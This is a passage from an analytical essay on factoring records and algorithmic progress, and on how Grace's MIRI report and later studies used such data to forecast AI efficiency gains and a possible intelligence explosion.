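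RSA-896 took about 30 GPU-years, 375 times as much GPU time as the Paderborn run. By the formula, the quadratic sieve could factor a number of roughly 190 digits in that time, compared with the 270 digits of RSA-896. By this estimate, 61 of the 141 digits added to the record since 1994 came from better hardware, bigger budgets and better code for the old method, and the other 80 came from the number field sieve and its refinements. This is a long extrapolation, and the two jobs may have used different GPUs.

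The test doesn't isolate the effect of hardware either, because the Paderborn program is new. It has about 63,000 lines of code written for GPUs, and it uses a standard trick of accepting a remainder with one prime above the usual bound, which can be used if another remainder contains the same prime. The developers estimate that the job would have taken about 1,200 GPU-hours without this trick, so the trick alone made it 1.7 times as fast. The times for RSA-100 with identical software give a cleaner comparison of hardware. A Titan RTX, from a GPU generation introduced in 2018, takes 219 seconds, and an RTX 5070 Ti, from the 2025 generation, takes 85.

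### Why did the records slow down after 2009?

RSA-260 is only about 16 times harder to factor than RSA-768, and RSA-896 about 41 times harder, according to the formula for computing effort. If computing per dollar had continued to grow tenfold every four years, a team with the RSA-768 budget could have factored RSA-260 in late 2014 and RSA-896 in 2016, without any improvement in algorithms. Both were actually factored in September 2026.

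Slower hardware progress could explain some of the delay. If computing per dollar had grown only tenfold every 14 years, that would explain all of the delay to RSA-260, but only if nothing else had improved since 2009. The comparison on identical processors shows that the software did improve.

More direct evidence also suggests that people could have factored larger numbers sooner. The RSA-250 team used about 12,000 cores in parallel to find relations. Thomé expected RSA-260 to take three times as much computation as RSA-250, or eight to nine months on the same number of cores. He told students in 2022 that the software could handle larger problems, with "no technology barrier at this point". Yet nobody announced a new record for another four years.

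Academic teams, however, have to obtain computing time. Boudot and colleagues had a grant of 32 million core-hours (about 3,650 core-years) on a European supercomputer, less than half of what RSA-260 would have required, and other institutions contributed additional time. The team also wanted to compare factoring with discrete logarithms, not to factor the longest number possible. They spent roughly 4,100 core-years on the two 240-digit problems, more than three-quarters of it on the discrete logarithm.

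Prize money seems to have mattered less. Thomé says the RSA-768 computation began in February 2008, so the largest step in the series came after the prizes had ended. He describes it as a much larger undertaking than RSA-200, which suggests that the fast growth up to 2009 was partly due to an unusually large effort. Some of the later slowdown may just be a return to smaller efforts.

Employees of AI companies set the 2026 records on idle GPUs, which fits this explanation well. AI Impacts had said that the use of other people's spare computers might have had a large effect on earlier records. *Is RSA broken?* describes the recent factorizations as "faster engineering, not a math break".

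Ability still played some part, since the GPUs couldn't be used for this until someone adapted the software to them. If Thomé's estimate for RSA-260 is right, each GPU-year in Lu's run replaced about 600 core-years on the processors used for RSA-250. It's unclear whether to count this as hardware or software progress, since it needed both.

Numbers much larger than RSA-896 could probably have been factored too. According to the technews summary, Weis thinks 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre-scale GPU resources. By the formula for the computation required, a 1024-bit number is about 30 times harder to factor than RSA-896, so it would take around 900 GPU-years. If the later steps scaled as well as the sieving, 2,048 GPUs could finish in a little over five months.

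## How has the evidence been used to forecast AI, and is factoring a good guide?

MIRI published Grace's report to help study what it called "intelligence explosion microeconomics". An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which then do the same even faster. Whether it could happen depends partly on how much improvement researchers get from a given amount of work on algorithms.

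Grace reasoned that once machines are as intelligent as people, increasing intelligence further will be an algorithmic problem, so the history of other algorithms might show what to expect. For example, if algorithms reliably took between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. If progress came in large jumps, one group could more easily get far ahead of the others. She also warned that progress might be faster than in the past, because advanced AI systems could be more productive researchers than people and would probably attract far more investment.

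### Six domains and one headline figure

The table gives the main results from Grace's summary. SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Mixed integer programming is a type of optimisation in which some quantities must be whole numbers.

| Domain | Progress | Hardware's share of it |
|---|---|---|
| SAT | 5–15% a year in competitions | not given |
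| Game playing | chess: about 50 rating points a year for four decades; Go: about one stone a year for three | about half in both, from rough estimates |
| Factoring | about 5.5 digits a year | unclear |
| Physics simulations | large speedups in a variety of simulations | about half |
| Operations research | some mixed integer programming solvers doubled in speed every year | not given |
| Machine learning | steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, with some faster recent progress in vision | not given |

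The headline figure is that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware. In her conclusion, Grace bases the claim that the two were roughly equal mainly on chess, Go and physics simulations. Factoring can't be evidence for the figure because it is unclear how much of its progress came from hardware.

The summary fits even the other fields only loosely. AI Impacts used a hardware rate of tenfold growth in computing per dollar every four years, or 78 percent a year. On a logarithmic scale, a gain of 5 to 15 percent a year in SAT is only about 8 to 24 percent as large as the hardware gain, while a yearly doubling in mixed integer programming is about 120 percent as large. The physics results came from a 2004 report that seems to have been an appeal for more support for such simulations, and Grace thought its examples were probably selected to show fast progress.

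Factoring supports another of her findings, that chess, Go and factoring made "fairly consistent amounts of progress" on the scale of a few years. This finding needs some qualification, because the factoring record grew by about 4 digits a year before 2002, about 9 a year afterwards, and then less than 2 a year.

### Who has relied on the factoring data?

Hardly anyone seems to have used the factoring evidence to forecast AI. The economist Robin Hanson read a draft of the report and discussed it in 2013 in *Why does hardware grow like algorithms*. He found it odd that hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates, because large, highly coordinated companies make the hardware and many small groups make the algorithms. He quoted Grace's results for chess, Go and physics simulations, but not those for factoring.

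Hanson suggested that researchers always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms, and that faster hardware lets them explore more. He later added that people may already know better algorithms that don't work well on small computers. The number field sieve would have been a good example, since it is slower than the quadratic sieve on short numbers. If Hanson is right, algorithmic progress should slow when hardware progress does, and self-improving software is less likely to make huge gains.

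AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the 50 to 100 percent figure "with low confidence". It also lists the largest number factored among the areas Grace measured, and links to the group's updated factoring page. It reproduces Grace's statement that the hardware share is unclear, but a reader could still easily conclude that factoring supports the figure. AI Impacts wrote that it had not recently examined the topic carefully, so this isn't an independent estimate.

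Thompson and Sherry (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, cite Grace for factoring, which they mention along with SAT as a case in which earlier research had quantified progress in an algorithm. This is a bit generous, because Grace could not say how much the algorithms had improved, but none of their own results depend on Grace's work. They identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers, with each family containing all the algorithms that solve the same problem. About half the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year. The median family improved by 6 percent a year on problems of size one thousand, 15 percent at one million and 28 percent at one billion.

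This is much better evidence about algorithms in general than a survey of six fields. However, Thompson and Sherry counted an improvement only if it reduced the theoretical growth of the worst-case running time. That rule would presumably include the switch to the number field sieve, but in factoring, at least, it excludes a lot of practical progress, such as the nearly threefold gain that Boudot and colleagues measured on identical processors and the adaptation of the software to GPUs.

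Ajeya Cotra made more direct use of Grace's report in a 2020 forecast of when someone could afford the computation to train a transformative AI system. She estimated how quickly better algorithms would reduce that computation, starting from halving times in Grace's report, as summarised by Paul Christiano, and a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown at OpenAI. Hernandez and Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, halving every 2.5 years. Factoring probably played no part, because Grace's section on it contains no halving time and Christiano would have had to work one out himself.

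More recent research on whether AI could speed up its own development barely uses Grace. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, cite her only for the point that software may have improved about as fast as hardware. They cite Hanson's post when they raise the objection to their own argument that growing computing power may have been the main reason software improved. Their argument depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems do all the research and r is above 1, their model predicts that progress accelerates even if hardware stays fixed.

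Eth and Davidson report central estimates of r that all come from the research group Epoch AI. These are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning and 3.5 for SAT, with none for factoring. For algorithms in general, they get a very rough value of 4 by dividing Thompson and Sherry's 28 percent a year by 7 percent, the approximate yearly growth in programming jobs and computer science degrees in the US.

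### Objections to using factoring as a guide

In the online discussion of Grace's report, one commenter suggested that she had chosen problems with easily available data, "so as to start under the streetlight". Grace had already conceded much of this, writing that the best-known problems might be those with unusually fast or slow progress. She recommended giving more weight to problems that people singled out early than to those they chose after some progress.

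Factoring does well by that standard, since RSA Data Security published its list in 1991, long before anyone could factor most of the numbers on it. But there may be a selection effect in the other direction. Cryptographers adopted factoring because nobody knew a fast way to do it. If someone had found one in the 1980s, progress would have jumped enormously, and there would have been no RSA challenge and no long series of records to study. Progress on problems used in cryptography is therefore likely to be slow and fairly smooth.

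Thompson and Sherry think a small number of case studies is unlikely to be representative, because progress in just four of their families differed by orders of magnitude. Grace argued that trends that hold across a range of fields probably hold in other fields too, and that even an optimistic sample is informative about the high end. That is a reasonable defence of the survey as a whole, but it doesn't help much with a single field.

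Factoring is also narrow and mature. Specialists have spent decades on one precisely defined problem, whereas AI researchers look for general methods, and a fairly simple new architecture can improve performance on many tasks at once. Some narrow problems do have wide uses. Another commenter on Grace's report recalled that researchers in AI planning had once obtained tenfold speedups by translating their problems into SAT, but there is no similar example for factoring.

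On the other hand, factoring wasn't always mature. The two sieves date from 1981 and about 1990, yet no single step in the record was worth more than about six years of earlier progress. Some AI breakthroughs have also looked rather like progress in factoring. Grace quotes an email from the AI researcher Yann LeCun about the 2012 ImageNet image recognition competition, in which Geoffrey Hinton's team had an error rate of 15 percent when everyone else had about 25. LeCun wrote that the team had used "my good old convolutional net", and gave most of the credit to a very efficient GPU implementation and eight months of trying out tricks. The factorization of RSA-155 in 2026 was much like this, since it used new GPU code to run an old method, the quadratic sieve.

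People may also make faster progress on things they can easily measure than on things they care about. Grace accepted this and thought her figures would tend to overestimate the progress that matters. Cotra gave a similar reason for choosing a slower rate: large groups of researchers can work directly on a benchmark, but nobody had yet trained a transformative system, so they couldn't directly try to make one cheaper to train. In factoring, the measure is nearly the same as the goal, so the record is more trustworthy than most AI benchmarks but also less similar to them.

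The lack of data on research effort is probably a bigger problem. Grace wanted to know how much improvement comes from a year of an intelligent person's time, but she could mostly collect only results. She argued that results are still informative because effort usually stays about the same over a few years, so a sudden jump in results probably has another cause. Factoring fits this assumption badly. Thirteen people factored RSA-768 and six factored RSA-240, while in 2026 individual employees of AI companies set records with the help of AI agents. Team size is also a crude measure of effort, since much of the progress came from ideas that other people had published years earlier. Without a better measure, nobody can calculate r for factoring, which is the number most needed in the debate about an intelligence explosion.

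### How fast do the algorithms behind language models improve?

When Grace wrote her report, there was little direct evidence on algorithmic progress in AI, so fields such as factoring were more attractive as substitutes. There are now many direct estimates, most of which measure how quickly the training computation needed for a given level of performance falls.

A 2024 paper by Anson Ho and colleagues, mostly at Epoch AI, estimated that this computation had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a total gain of about 22,000-fold. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, compares this estimate with two others: a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about fourfold a year, and an estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025) of threefold a year. All three imply halving times of six to eight months.

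The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, while Ho's paper is about training them. Still, the method in *The Price of Progress* is close to the one Grace proposed for isolating the contribution of software. It tracks the price of a given level of performance, considers only open models to exclude the effects of competition, and divides out the fall in hardware prices.

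Other methods give higher figures. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses two of Meta's Llama families to estimate how much models improve with extra computation, and attributes any further improvement to software. Its results range from fourfold to eightfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a much larger number. It tracks the least computation that any model has needed to reach each of several capability levels, fits a line for each level, and averages the slopes with subjective weights.

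Ho reviewed the evidence again in February 2026, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He points out that such lines are often based on a handful of models, and that one critique implies growth rates up to nine times slower than those in his own 2024 paper, which assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. His best guess is now tenfold growth a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between twofold and 50-fold, but he calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". He also thinks better training data may account for much of the gain. If so, that part of the gain has no counterpart in factoring, which doesn't involve training.

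The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of twofold to sixfold a year for algorithmic progress and says that the computation used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then have contributed 43 to 111 percent as much as computation. This range is close to Grace's headline figure of 50 to 100 percent but doesn't confirm it, because the growth in computation includes bigger budgets as well as better hardware. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports a much smaller contribution from algorithms. At the frontier, computation grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared across developers made training only 7.5 times as efficient, a contribution about 24 percent as large on the same scale. That percentage excludes individual developers' own techniques,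 and the computation required to reach a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61.

Nearly all of these rates are far above those in factoring. If the number field sieve became 4 to 11 times as efficient between RSA-155 and RSA-768, it improved by about 14 to 26 percent a year. If efficiency in AI triples each year, AI developers make as much progress in one year as factoring researchers made in five to eight. But the gain over the quadratic sieve was about 350-fold in the same period, or roughly 77 percent a year, so the gap between the two fields depends a lot on which older algorithm is used for comparison.

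### Do the gains in AI also depend on scale?

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, had the same problem when they looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small transformers, the kind of neural network used in current language models, and changed one component at a time to see how much more computation the model needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The improvements also overlapped. Together they made training 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older kind of network, but multiplying their separate gains gives 21.7.

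The researchers then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of performance, and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that switching from LSTMs to early transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352. Balancing model size and the amount of training data better added a factor of 3.7, and everything else a factor of 2.6. The total improvement is about 3,360-fold, and 88 percent of it, measured logarithmically, comes from the first two changes, which help more at larger scale.

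The number field sieve shows the same pattern, since its advantage over the quadratic sieve grows with the length of the number. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the rate of progress depends on the baseline. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that use a technique called mixture of experts, which makes training about twice as efficient at any size. The efficiency of the series grows by 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers.

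It is unclear how far to trust the total. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and according to Epoch AI's review, the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of computation. Ho also points out that models had recently become more capable without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves the question open for lack of data. Scale probably matters a lot for progress in AI, but nobody has yet tested this directly on large models.

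### What can factoring add?

Factoring can't provide the number forecasters most want, which is how fast AI algorithms become more efficient. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether AI progress could keep accelerating with fixed computing hardware and a fixed number of human researchers. It does in 49 percent of his simulations. The rate of efficiency progress is the largest source of uncertainty, and the estimates he considers differ by a factor of ten. AI progress keeps accelerating in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency rates, but in 85 percent of those with the fastest fifth. Rates from factoring are of little use here because they are much lower than the direct estimates.

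Tadepalli's model also requires progress in capability, meaning the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Factoring has no equivalent, because a better factoring algorithm only does the same task with less computation.

Factoring is more useful as a well-understood example of an algorithm that helps more at larger scale. The evidence for this effect in AI is extrapolated from small experiments, whereas in factoring the effect has a mathematical explanation and people have used both sieves on the same 155-digit number.

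This matters for the debate about fixed hardware. Ho argues that if the best algorithmic ideas help only at large scale, a lack of computation could hold back automated AI researchers. Gundlach and colleagues add that researchers could overlook such ideas because they may look unimpressive in small experiments. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation, and that more efficient algorithms reduce the computation that experiments need.

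The number field sieve gives some support to each side. With the amount of computation used to factor RSA-155, it could factor numbers only about 8 digits longer than the quadratic sieve could, so most of its later benefit would have been out of reach on fixed hardware. But mathematicians could tell from the formulas for running time, without factoring a 232-digit number, that it was the better method for long numbers, although not exactly where the advantage would begin. AI researchers have no equally good theory of why one architecture scales better than another, so for now they have to extrapolate from experiments.
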